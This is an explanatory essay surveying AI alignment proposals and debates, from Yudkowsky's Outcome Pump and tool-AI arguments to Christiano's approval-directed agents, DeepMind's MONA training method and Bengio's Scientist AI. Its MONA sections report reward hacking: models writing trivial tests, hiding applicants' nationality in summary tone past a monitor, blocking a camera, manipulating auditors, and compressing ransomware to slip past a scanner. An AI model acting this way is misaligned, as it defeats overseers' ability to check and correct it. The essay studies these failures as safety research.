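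Turner answered that values can tolerate errors that an evaluator cannot. A person's love for his mother, for example, can last without taking one exactly correct form. An AI that cares about diamonds will try to avoid mistakes about them, whereas one that cares about evaluations will look for mistakes that raise its score. The critics doubted that this difference is so clear. An AI that wants diamonds might find a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and would then have to decide how impure a diamond can be. With a strong enough incentive to save money, it could broaden its idea of a diamond too much.

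In a later exchange, a defender of Turner's approach granted that its advantage was not obvious but still found it more promising. He asked why, if people could understand an AI's thinking well enough to catch it fooling the evaluator, they wouldn't use that understanding to give it the right aims. His opponent replied that people often don't know what the right aims are. They may want the AI only to do some scientific work, and for that he would rather have an AI that aims at evaluations.

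Turner's objection seems strongest to me against the SmartVault as ARC describes it, where the planner explicitly maximises a score. It is a weaker reason to give up on eliciting latent knowledge. Anyone training an AI to care about diamonds will need to find out whether it has learned to care about pictures of them instead, and will have the same difficulty if the AI understands things the trainer cannot check.

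## The view that any plan powerful enough is dangerous

ARC and Turner hope that better training could produce an AI whose plans are both powerful and safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more pessimistic because he thinks the danger comes from the plans themselves. He, his colleague Nate Soares and the alignment researcher John Wentworth argue that most plans that would achieve a very hard goal would do serious harm along the way. On this view, anything that reliably finds plans for achieving very hard goals is dangerous, regardless of its training.

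### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky first illustrated the idea in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that has no mind. It contains a time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. If you connect it to a coin, ask for heads and flip the coin, you get heads.

The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times in 100. In general, the probability that o is the final outcome is proportional to p(o) × (1 − r(o)), where p(o) is the probability of o without resets and r(o) is the chance that o causes a reset.

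In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a regret button, and it almost always resets any future in which you press that button. You reach for the button, but a burning beam falls on you before you can press it.

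If you forbid explosions, she might fall from a window and break her neck. You could keep adding rules, but you can't anticipate every bad way out of a building. You also care about her health, her state of mind and the people who might die saving her. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything a person values. In a 2024 note, he explains that the story is about how much one would have to get a machine to value, and that he never doubted a very intelligent machine could *understand* what people value.

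The formula also shows why the pump's power matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firefighter would save your mother in one future in a hundred and the gas main would explode in one in a million. If the pump is twice as likely to keep a future with the explosion as one with the firefighter, you get about one explosion for every 5,000 rescues. If it is a million times as likely, you get about 100 explosions for every rescue. A weak pump mostly gives you what would have happened anyway, which is usually what people would recognise as a rescue.

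### A tool that only shows its plans

A natural reply is to let the machine propose plans and leave people to carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. As *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* describes it, an *agent* calculates which action would score best and takes it, while a *tool* does the same calculation but displays the result, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.

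Karnofsky based his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one, and the driver can ignore it. He thought nearly all software worked like this or easily could. He saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its user, because its instructions don't tell it to maximise anything through what it displays. *Tools versus agents*, a response from the same month, gives a simple example in which someone asks a tool to prevent human suffering. The tool offers two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases, and the person picks the second.

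Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argues that the tool Karnofsky sketched is much less simple than it sounds, though not that it is impossible or a bad idea. It points out that the sketch has the machine score every possible action, which no real planner can do. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check a solution by turning the faces, researchers needed about 30 years to get a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A real planner takes shortcuts, and the plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the score.

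The display is a further difficulty. If you ask Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. Yudkowsky imagines a tool that recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer. People can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as the tool predicts, so they have to take the answer on faith. (They could still make the protein and test it, which is why so much of the later argument is about what testing would miss.)

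After a dozen answers like this, the user might change the score to favour plans people can understand. The tool would then be choosing explanations for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that he will soon die of it, whatever he does. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the score rewarded only good results and ignored accuracy, the tool might tell the patient something false because believing it would lead him to take a high-scoring action.

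Karnofsky's tool avoids the fatal report because it displays its results through a fixed routine that it has not been asked to optimise. The protein is still a risk, because the tool selects the sequence for its predicted result and a person must still decide whether to use it.

### The argument in numbered steps

MIRI published a series of long conversations about this in late 2021, including a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, summarised the debate for a newsletter, and Shah and Yudkowsky went through the summary together. Wentworth's version is in Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which retells a conversation with him in paraphrase. Together they give an argument like this:

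1. People will want AI to do something very hard in the real world, such as curing cancer or preventing anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.
2. A plan for such a task will work only if whatever produced it forecast the consequences, looked for obstacles and searched for ways around them. A long list of shallow rules of thumb will not be enough.
3. Most plans that would work involve acquiring resources and removing obstacles, because these help with almost any goal.
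4. Most ways of doing this are bad for people. Human values are complicated, and few plans happen to respect them.
5. People cannot reliably pick out the exceptions by examining the plans.
6. No known training method reliably gets a planner to prefer the exceptions.

So a system that can do the task will, by default, produce a plan that ends in catastrophe, whether the system or its owners carry it out.

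Yudkowsky might not accept this as a full statement of his view. He asked Shah not to call it his main argument, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah had also written that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain the planner's goals, but Yudkowsky preferred to say that people should expect catastrophe by default, since he did not want to rule out other solutions.

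Wentworth explains the fourth premise by the length of a description. A rule for pursuing a goal efficiently is short, he says, whereas an account of what people value takes a great many bits. Each extra bit halves the share of plans that fit. If a plan had to satisfy 20 bits of human values as well as work, only about one working plan in a million would be safe. (Wentworth doesn't give a number.)

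For the fifth, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines. Its output is megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators to put trillions of atoms in place, and nobody could check what all of them were for. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, makes the same claim about any AI proposal strong enough to end the danger from AI.

### Asking an oracle to cure cancer

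Wentworth asks his listener to picture a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. The list doesn't depend on any machine having goals or making decisions. Wentworth thinks people badly misjudge how many reasonable plans they would get if they asked an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, for 100 plans from this list. They may expect to find about half of them reasonable and throw the rest away.

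A careful reader would remove some plans, such as killing everyone who has cancer. Other dangerous plans would be harder to spot. In one, a company that treats tumours well might make a great deal of money, then buy its rivals, most of the world's laboratory equipment and enough political influence that no regulator could overrule it. Each step would look like ordinary business. Another might use a drug that shrinks tumours but has another effect 15 years later, after every trial has finished. The reader might also reject a harmless plan because it looked strange.

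Suppose that the reader catches 99 per cent of the harmful plans and never rejects a harmless one. The result still depends heavily on what the oracle proposes:

| Harmless share of the oracle's plans | Harmless share of the plans that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The developers could instead train the oracle to produce only plans that seem reasonable. That might raise the share of harmless plans, but it also rewards the oracle for producing plans that seem reasonable and are not. Raemon was unsure whether this training would help or hurt.

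The argument is weakest where it moves from the list of all working plans to the plans an oracle would propose. Nearly all working plans could be harmful without nearly all of a particular oracle's proposals being harmful. An oracle that learned from medical journals will suggest a drug trial far more often than a corporate conquest. Wentworth needs the further claim that familiar plans stop working as tasks get harder, so that the oracle has to look among unfamiliar ones. This could well be true of some tasks, but counting plans doesn't show that it is true of curing cancer.

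### What follows for avoidance

If the six premises are right, changing the training method would not be enough to achieve the avoidance that ARC considered, because any method that produces a plan for the task will probably produce a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky applied this view to several of Ngo's suggestions. He saw no significant improvement in an AI that states plans without executing them, if people could use those plans to save the world. If the plans were too weak for that, he thought the AI would be "strategically isomorphic to a rock". He thought an AI that does alignment research better than people can would be dangerous however it did the work, and he compared asking for one weak enough to be safe to asking for "nonwet water". By the same reasoning, rewarding an AI only for steps that people approve would either fail to produce a strong enough plan or produce one with the usual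 dangers.

He also thinks optimists avoid this conclusion by being vague about what their AI would do. In his account, they imagine it providing complete recipes for building advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint about a proof when asked how safe it is.

The remaining way to avoid such plans is not to build AI that can produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for development to stop.

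### How hard does a task have to be?

Ngo replied to Wentworth's argument by replacing "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, with proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company in between. The argument has the same form each time, but it plainly fails for chess. Ngo was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy, and he wanted to know why curing cancer would also count as dangerous.

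People need a lot of initiative and long-range planning to do difficult science. But evolution selected people very strongly for acting in the world and hardly at all for abstract thought, which is why a chess program can beat them so easily. Ngo thought an AI might become better than people at science while remaining much worse at gaining power. He therefore denied that the second premise holds for every task people find hard. He agreed that a more strategic system would do such tasks better, but claimed that developers who select for doing a task very well won't necessarily get a more strategic system.

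Some commenters answered that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how much it involves the rest of the world. A proof can be hard without involving anything outside mathematics, but founding a company means outwitting competitors, and a system that can do that is close to noticing that it could outwit people in general. Ngo asked why the danger should begin there and not at tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. One critic admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold. Another said that even chess is unsafe for an arbitrarily powerful optimiser, which might drug the grandmaster it is playing. Ngo replied that everyone agrees that arbitrarily powerful optimisers are dangerous, and that he was asking about the first AI that could do something useful enough to matter.

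Ngo also doubted that Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism, meaning the choice of actions for their consequences, was precise enough to support such confident conclusions. He asked for predictions that had been made from it in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He said that people judge calculus by whether it describes how the planets behave, not by whether it discovers one. Ngo replied that with calculus it is clear what fits and what doesn't. This is a serious problem for the second premise, because if nobody can say beforehand which systems count as dangerous planners, an AI that does impressive work harmlessly is no evidence against the premise, and one that misbehaves is little evidence for it.

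Shah accepts more of the argument than Ngo does. He agrees that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is a major danger and that people will build systems that do it. He disagrees with the last two premises. A plan that people carry out themselves can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that they do not realise where it is leading. Shah thinks there is a fair chance that people will keep noticing where plans are leading until AI is capable enough to help end the danger. He also thinks training might give planners good enough goals without much special effort.

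Shah and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI will produce plans useful enough to make the world safe before it produces plans too complicated to check. Shah expects an AI's rules of thumb to become less shallow gradually, which would leave a long stretch in which its plans are useful and people can still understand them. He thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change.

### Small tasks and short feedback

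In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano expects early systems to learn smaller tasks, where developers can quickly see what worked, and then to combine these abilities in large projects that at first involve many people, so they would not need to find one enormous plan. Training would continue as the AI gradually became more capable, so nobody would have to train a system on easy problems and then trust it with a vastly harder one. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single decisive act, and says that AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research or by showing convincingly how dangerous unaligned systems are.

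This contradicts the second premise as it applies to a single planner, and Christiano also thinks the fifth is probably wrong. He says that in almost every field of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Experiments are needed to find out how well people can check AI's work. He called Yudkowsky's reasoning about consequentialism "too sloppy to get to correct conclusions".

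Christiano still thinks there could be plans that people could study for a very long time without seeing what is wrong, and ARC's report relies on such plans. But because AI systems are fast and cheap to run, he expects them to transform the world well before they need to understand much that people don't.

Judging by his remark about alignment research, Yudkowsky would call lethally powerful work dangerous even if it consisted of many small tasks that were each easy to check. Someone could check each purchase the cancer company makes and still miss what the purchases are for. Christiano's proposal therefore needs somebody, or some AI, to evaluate the project as a whole.

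### Would the supervisors improve too?

In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, discussed whether AI could do this. Alfour explained his doubt with a thought experiment. A supervising AI helps people judge plans that reach up to a day ahead, and a planning AI learns not to propose bad ones. The planning AI then becomes able to plan years ahead. It proposes a bad plan on that scale, and the people and the supervising AI approve it.

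Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan years ahead without ever carrying out a plan that long. Whatever the answer, he expected to be able to explain why the supervisor could learn the same way. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for learning techniques and try ten of them, and that the tenth might work. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the same ten results, so there was no reason to expect only the planner to improve.

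In the simple design they discussed, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of one network and learn from the same experience. People judge both with the supervisor's help, rewarding the planner when they like the expected consequences of its plan and the supervisor when they judge its answers to be accurate. Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the predictions implicit in the planner's choices, though he did not expect either to forecast the world perfectly.

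The thought experiment depends on a mechanism that would help only the planner, and Alfour never gave one. But Christiano's answer shows only that the supervisor *could* know what the planner knows. Like ARC's reporter, the supervisor might not use that knowledge in its answers, and Christiano said his own work focused on this case.

By the end, Alfour was more worried about what happens outside the network. An AI that uses notes, tools and other AI systems becomes part of a larger system, and the supervisor can see less and less of the thinking that matters. The larger system might disempower everyone without any single part representing that aim. Christiano agreed that this was possible in principle but thought Alfour had only moved the problem to another system. If the first AI is hard to align only because it will build or join a second one that is hard to align, someone still has to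 explain why the second one is.

Christiano compared the worry to people wondering, before writing was invented, whether it would change what their descendants valued. He thought those people would have done better to leave their descendants in a good position to deal with the question. Alfour answered that machines would change far faster than human cultures did. Christiano replied that machines would also get faster at dealing with the consequences, so Alfour would have to show that the problem would grow faster than their ability to handle it.

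## The view that AI should be rewarded for steps people can follow

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014), published seven years before ARC's report, describes an agent that does not use the selection rule. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* restates Arthur's rule as choosing the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the human operator would think it a good action on reflection. The SmartVault's V(o) rates what the camera shows afterwards, whereas V(a) rates the action itself. An excellent predicted result therefore does not raise an action's rating unless Hugh would expect that result too.

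Arthur therefore acts only on ideas that look good to both him and Hugh. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if he could find better ones. Christiano thought Hugh could still gain a great deal. Arthur only has to predict Hugh's ratings, so Hugh can oversee many agents at once, and Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate each decision if he had hours to consider it, powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, and billions of these could add up to chess far better than his own. Once Arthur is reliable, he can help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

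Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates driving onto a bridge that collapses −1,000, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9 and Arthur takes the detour.

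Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be fairly harmless. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly and people would soon notice, whereas an AI with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. Christiano was less sure what would happen inside Arthur, who might pursue goals of his own to predict Hugh's ratings well. He hoped Arthur could also choose his internal calculations by Hugh's approval, and called this probably the most important question to follow up.

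### Two meanings of "process"

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, argued that developers should supervise an AI's process rather than its outcomes. They wanted to divide long tasks into short steps that each make sense alone. A review of medical evidence, for example, might have separate steps for finding trials, judging their quality and combining their results. People can check such steps today, while data on whether a long-term policy or research plan worked can be very expensive or impossible to collect. Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that training a whole system on its final result almost always improves that result, at least by one measure. But it also changes what the parts do, until nobody can interpret them separately.

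Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first took the idea to mean that people could see how the AI reasons. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* recounts the long exchange with Karnofsky that changed his reading. In Karnofsky's version, the AI thinks in a sealed environment, with no internet access or human contact, and then proposes a step. An auditor sometimes stops it there and judges how sensible the proposal looks before anyone carries it out. The developers use that judgement to train the AI only on what it did since its previous step.

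The AI could therefore spend five hours thinking in a way nobody can follow and then propose sending an email, and the auditor would only have to judge the email.

### How MONA works

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned this second version into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025, *MONA*). The AI is trained to maximize only the immediate reward for each step, and the person who gives that reward considers the step's later consequences.

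Write sᵢ for the situation at step i, aᵢ for the action and r for the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose the action that maximises

> r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action can score well because of what it makes possible ten steps later, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA removes everything after the first term and adds an approval A, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

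> r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action leads to. The AI then continues from the new situation, and the overseer judges its next action in the same way. The AI can complete long tasks one step at a time, but its training rewards only as much foresight as the overseer has.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high total reward through two or more steps that would not have earned it separately. In their main example, an AI writes tests for a program and gets a reward if the tests are correct, then writes the program and gets a reward if it passes those tests. Nobody checks whether the tests cover the whole problem. If the task is to count certain items in a list, the AI can write a single test that checks that an empty list gives zero, then write a program that always returns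 zero.

Suppose that the rater slightly prefers thorough tests, giving them 1.0 and weak ones 0.9, and that the AI's programs pass all of the weak tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. In the experiment, the reward for tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for code. With these invented scores, the sums are:

| Tests the AI writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total, which ordinary training maximises | What MONA maximises at the first step |
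|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training favours weak tests because they make the second step, writing the code, easy. Under MONA, the reward for the code isn't used to train the first step, so the rater's slight preference determines which tests the AI learns to write.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. At any step, a MONA agent can gain by controlling the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not by controlling any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to make the rater think well of its action.

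### The coding experiment

The team tested MONA in three settings. In each, they gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The coding task used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and a cleaned-up collection of basic Python problems. The model wrote ten tests per problem. A second copy of the model gave each test 1 point if it was valid and correct, and 0.3 if it was only one of these. The model was then rewarded for the share of these tests its program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers also held back ten to twenty good tests per problem that neither method used in training.

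Over ten training runs of each method, models trained the ordinary way earned more training reward than models trained with MONA, but their programs did worse on the hidden tests. Models under both methods tried weak tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to make the task artificially hard by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly affected what it learned.

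In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the lead researchers, why MONA did not learn to write weak tests, since they are the shortest to write and a rater who checks only correctness should give them full marks if they are correct. Lindner answered that such a rater would not push the model *towards* weak tests, and that the model had no tendency to write them at the start. He added that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone, and that the rater in the experiment probably gave fuller tests higher marks, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this preference for fuller tests realistic, since a person would also find it odd to see the same trivial test every time.

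So MONA's success here probably depended on a rater with some sense of what a good test looks like. That is a much weaker requirement than being able to spot the cheating, since a model given ordinary training with the same rater still learned to cheat. But if the first move of a reward hack looked just as good as an honest move, MONA's training would favor neither, and the model's existing habits would determine which one it made.

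### Loans and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, Gemini reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

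Models under ordinary training scored nearly perfectly, which should have been impossible unless they used the applicant's nationality. The MONA models scored about 70 per cent. The monitor penalised both kinds very little, by less than 0.002 out of 1 on average. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the performance of the ordinarily trained models fell sharply, while that of the MONA models did not change.

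The tone of the ordinary models' summaries carried hidden information about the applicant's nationality. For a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary praised her very low debt-to-income ratio when she was described as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was described as English.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. This makes it less clear that the model was learning to evade its monitor. The researchers think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training. The experiment does show that rewarding the final decision can teach a model to pass hidden information to its own next step.

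In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent got 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole, as long as this took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

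The researchers also tried settings between the two methods, in which the agent counted rewards over a limited number of future steps. Longer horizons led to more cheating. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors, at least one horizon let it do so without cheating. However, they had calculated the approval from an agent that already behaved correctly, and an overseer who had such an agent would not need to train another.

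A further test could not show whether MONA prevents cheating, because ordinary training produced no lasting cheating. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, and even hid information in their bids, but they always went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The team suspects the training set-up was at fault.

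### How outcomes can get back in

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not learning the outcomes of the actions they judge. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by changing how they calculated approval in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision set the summary's approval. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to the signal. The reward hack came back even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

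The team therefore arranged possible sources of approval roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | What limits it or can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The AI gets no credit for a plan the overseer could not complete |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the AI carries on | The overseer can misjudge the action |
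| Asks a prediction market or a research team | The forecasters may foresee a successful reward hack and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | The AI may nudge the overseer into completing a reward hack |
| Lets the AI finish in a simulator | The AI may learn any reward hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish in reality and uses the reward it gets | Nothing remains of MONA |

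The main experiments used the second method, but an overseer would find it hard to keep to it in practice. People who supervise an AI for months will see which of its projects succeeded and will then rate similar steps more highly, whether or not they know why those steps worked. A company that regularly retrains its approval model on such ratings would be rewarding outcomes after a delay.

Developers may also want overseers to consider some outcomes. In the comments on a blog post about *MONA* (by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah), one of the researchers recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using AI the immediate result of each action, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

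*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and extends it to approval that a model has learned. It also presents the table's last row as the limit of a gradual process, since MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. The grid experiment is the easiest of the three for outsiders to repeat, because Google DeepMind published the code for it, while the training procedure for the company's language models is proprietary.

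### A large step can hide a plan

MONA works best when a task divides into steps that are small enough for an overseer to follow but large enough for them to judge whether each one is a good idea. If the SmartVault's AI proposes all 4,000 actuator movements as a single step, the owner must approve or reject a plan they cannot follow, and MONA does not help. If each movement is a separate step, the owner can see that a lever moves two centimetres to the left but cannot tell whether it should.

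Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. They admit that this could severely restrict AI systems far more capable than people. An AI can also still cheat within one small step. In the coding task, it sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to every test. The researchers had to add a separate penalty for long programs to make this a poor strategy.

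Supporters of this view accept that an AI may still cheat within a single step, because they think such cheating is easier to detect and less dangerous than cheating across several. An AI with ten steps has many more ways to trick its overseer than an AI with one, and it can use the early steps to reach unfamiliar situations, where people are more likely to trust the numbers than their own judgement. The argument is plausible for steps of a fixed size, but it gives no reason to think an AI is safe if its single step is a finished design for a new drug.

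### Overseers who approve what they do not understand

An overseer who approves a step is imagining where it will lead, and the AI can exploit this. Filan gave Lindner an example he attributed to Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes a book and a person rates the first paragraph. The person imagines how the book will continue and likes it, without realising that it is propaganda for AI. The AI is then rewarded for a long-term plan that only looks good, even though it was trained only one step ahead.

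Lindner also said in the interview that a very capable AI could probably find ways to make a bad strategy look good. But he argued that the first steps of a reward hack usually look strange, and that an overseer can rate them below an ordinary step without knowing what is wrong. Training would favour such a first step only if it looked at least as good as the best honest alternative.

The team gives the example of an AI whose job is to make money on a computer. The AI discovers that it can send emails that install ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers train the AI against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the AI gets no extra reward for compressing the code, even if the overseer hasn't thought of this trick, because the overseer has no reason to think that compressed code is better.

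Byrnes agrees that the method would stop training from gradually reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence. He also thinks it trains the AI to manipulate its auditors, starting with helpful explanations of why a step makes sense and moving towards false ones when the auditors cannot check them. But he accepts Karnofsky's view that an AI trying to get a good mark for its next proposal is much less dangerous than one trying to escape.

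A commenter on the MONA post suggested telling raters to prefer several steps they can follow to a single step they can't, even when both reach the same correct answer. Other AI systems would debate each step to help the raters decide. MONA itself requires only that the overseer approve, so it needs something like this to keep to steps people can follow.

### Planning inside the AI

Training that gives an AI no reason to plan ahead does not prevent it from doing so. Farquhar and colleagues say that an AI might think about its own goals and take one action that commits its future selves to them. Its training would not reward this, but the kind of AI that does well in training might also do it. They do not think this is inevitable. They also point out that a series of steps that each look best to people could lead to a reward hack by accident, though they consider this much less dangerous than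 an AI searching for one.

Byrnes thinks the danger is greater, at least if the AI thinks a lot before each proposal. To make good proposals, it must set subgoals, invent strategies and consider how the auditors will react. It must also predict the future, because the auditors' opinions depend partly on what they expect to happen. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to also develop desires about the future, which next-step training would strengthen as long as they helped it earn good marks. In an unfamiliar situation, the AI might see a chance to get what it wants and take it, and further training would then come too late.

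Karnofsky agrees that this could happen but considers it noticeably less likely than an AI learning to pursue bad outcomes because people rewarded it for them. According to Byrnes, Karnofsky is optimistic partly because he imagines an AI that learns almost entirely by imitating human writing, and such an AI would plan mostly as people do. Byrnes is also optimistic about that kind of AI but doubts that it could transform the world. Christiano left open whether this could happen in 2014, and MONA's experiments do not test it, because they measure whether training rewards a reward hack and use models that are unlikely to have plans of their own.

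### Could such an AI do anything important?

Byrnes's main doubt is about performance. He thinks this approach would make the AI systems that matter most much less capable, perhaps with no limit to the loss. He asks the reader to imagine being the AI. You are writing an email, and you are certain that the world will end just before you press Send. Your boss will then read the email and send you to heaven or hell according to how sensible it looks. The world does not end, but you are just as certain that it will when you write the next email. An AI in this position would not care at all about next week's meeting, while even a lazy employee would care a little.

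Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier how it tempers its steel bolts. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor who has not worked on the project cannot know that. Because the AI has no goal of making the aeroplane fly, the auditor has to pick out the one useful question from thousands or even a million that look equally sensible. Byrnes expects that the auditor would have to redo much of the project to do this.

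He sees a similar problem when an AI needs to learn something. It might say that it is unsure about laser safety rules and ask to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor cannot tell whether the AI is really unsure, and its training rewards requests that look useful, whether or not granting them would teach it anything new.

Farquhar and colleagues answer part of this with a mathematical proof. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. The AI then chooses the action after which the expert would do best. If it does this at every step, it earns at least as much on average as the expert would by doing the whole task, and it can earn more. If whoever gives the approval had perfect foresight, the AI would do as well as any AI could. MONA can therefore go beyond imitation, but Byrnes's objection concerns an auditor who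 cannot estimate these rewards, so the proof does not answer it.

The researchers answer that, in practice, judging a step is usually easier than thinking of it. An AI could also work faster and on a larger scale than people, or come up with a new strategy and explain why it would work. In the comments on their post, one of them considered an AI that books a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then see the menu and approve going back. The AI would be slightly inefficient but still useful.

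An overseer can correct a wrong click because the mistake is visible on the screen. The bolt example is harder because the relevant knowledge has built up over months inside the AI. Byrnes's objection is much weaker if the AI can record its reasons in a form that auditors can check. Otherwise, as he describes, auditors must either repeat the work or approve whatever sounds sensible.

Byrnes limits his conclusion to AI that learns somewhat like a human brain, and says it might not apply to language models. He also thinks the method might not hold today's systems back, and could even help them. The MONA team does not recommend the method for today's systems, because developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They developed it for future systems whose reward hacking people will no longer be able to recognise.

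### What the method rules out

In the second game of their 2016 match, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce such a move with MONA, because an overseer who had to rate it before seeing the rest of the game would have marked it down.

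They accept this loss because most tasks lack exact rules for judging success, such as Go's rules for who has won. In these tasks, a strange plan with an excellent score may be a real discovery or may exploit a fault in the scoring, and people cannot always tell which. MONA gives an AI no reason to learn either kind of plan. A cure that works for reasons no overseer could have foreseen would therefore earn no approval unless the AI could explain it well enough to convince the overseer before anyone tried it.

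## The view that AI should only predict, or act only on plans proved safe

A MONA agent still acts, even though its training rewards only one step at a time. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, would rather build powerful AI that does not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI*, which explains what it observes and answers questions but has no goals. It is roughly the SmartVault's predictor without the plan search. Other researchers would keep the search, even if it finds plans nobody understands, as long as a proof shows that a plan is safe before anyone carries it out.

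### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what causes what and gives each one a probability in the light of the data. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, taking all the theories into account. The theories get their probabilities from Bayes' rule:

> P(theory | data) is proportional to P(theory) × P(data | theory)

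The first factor favours short theories, and each extra bit of description halves it. The second favours theories that make the observed data likely.

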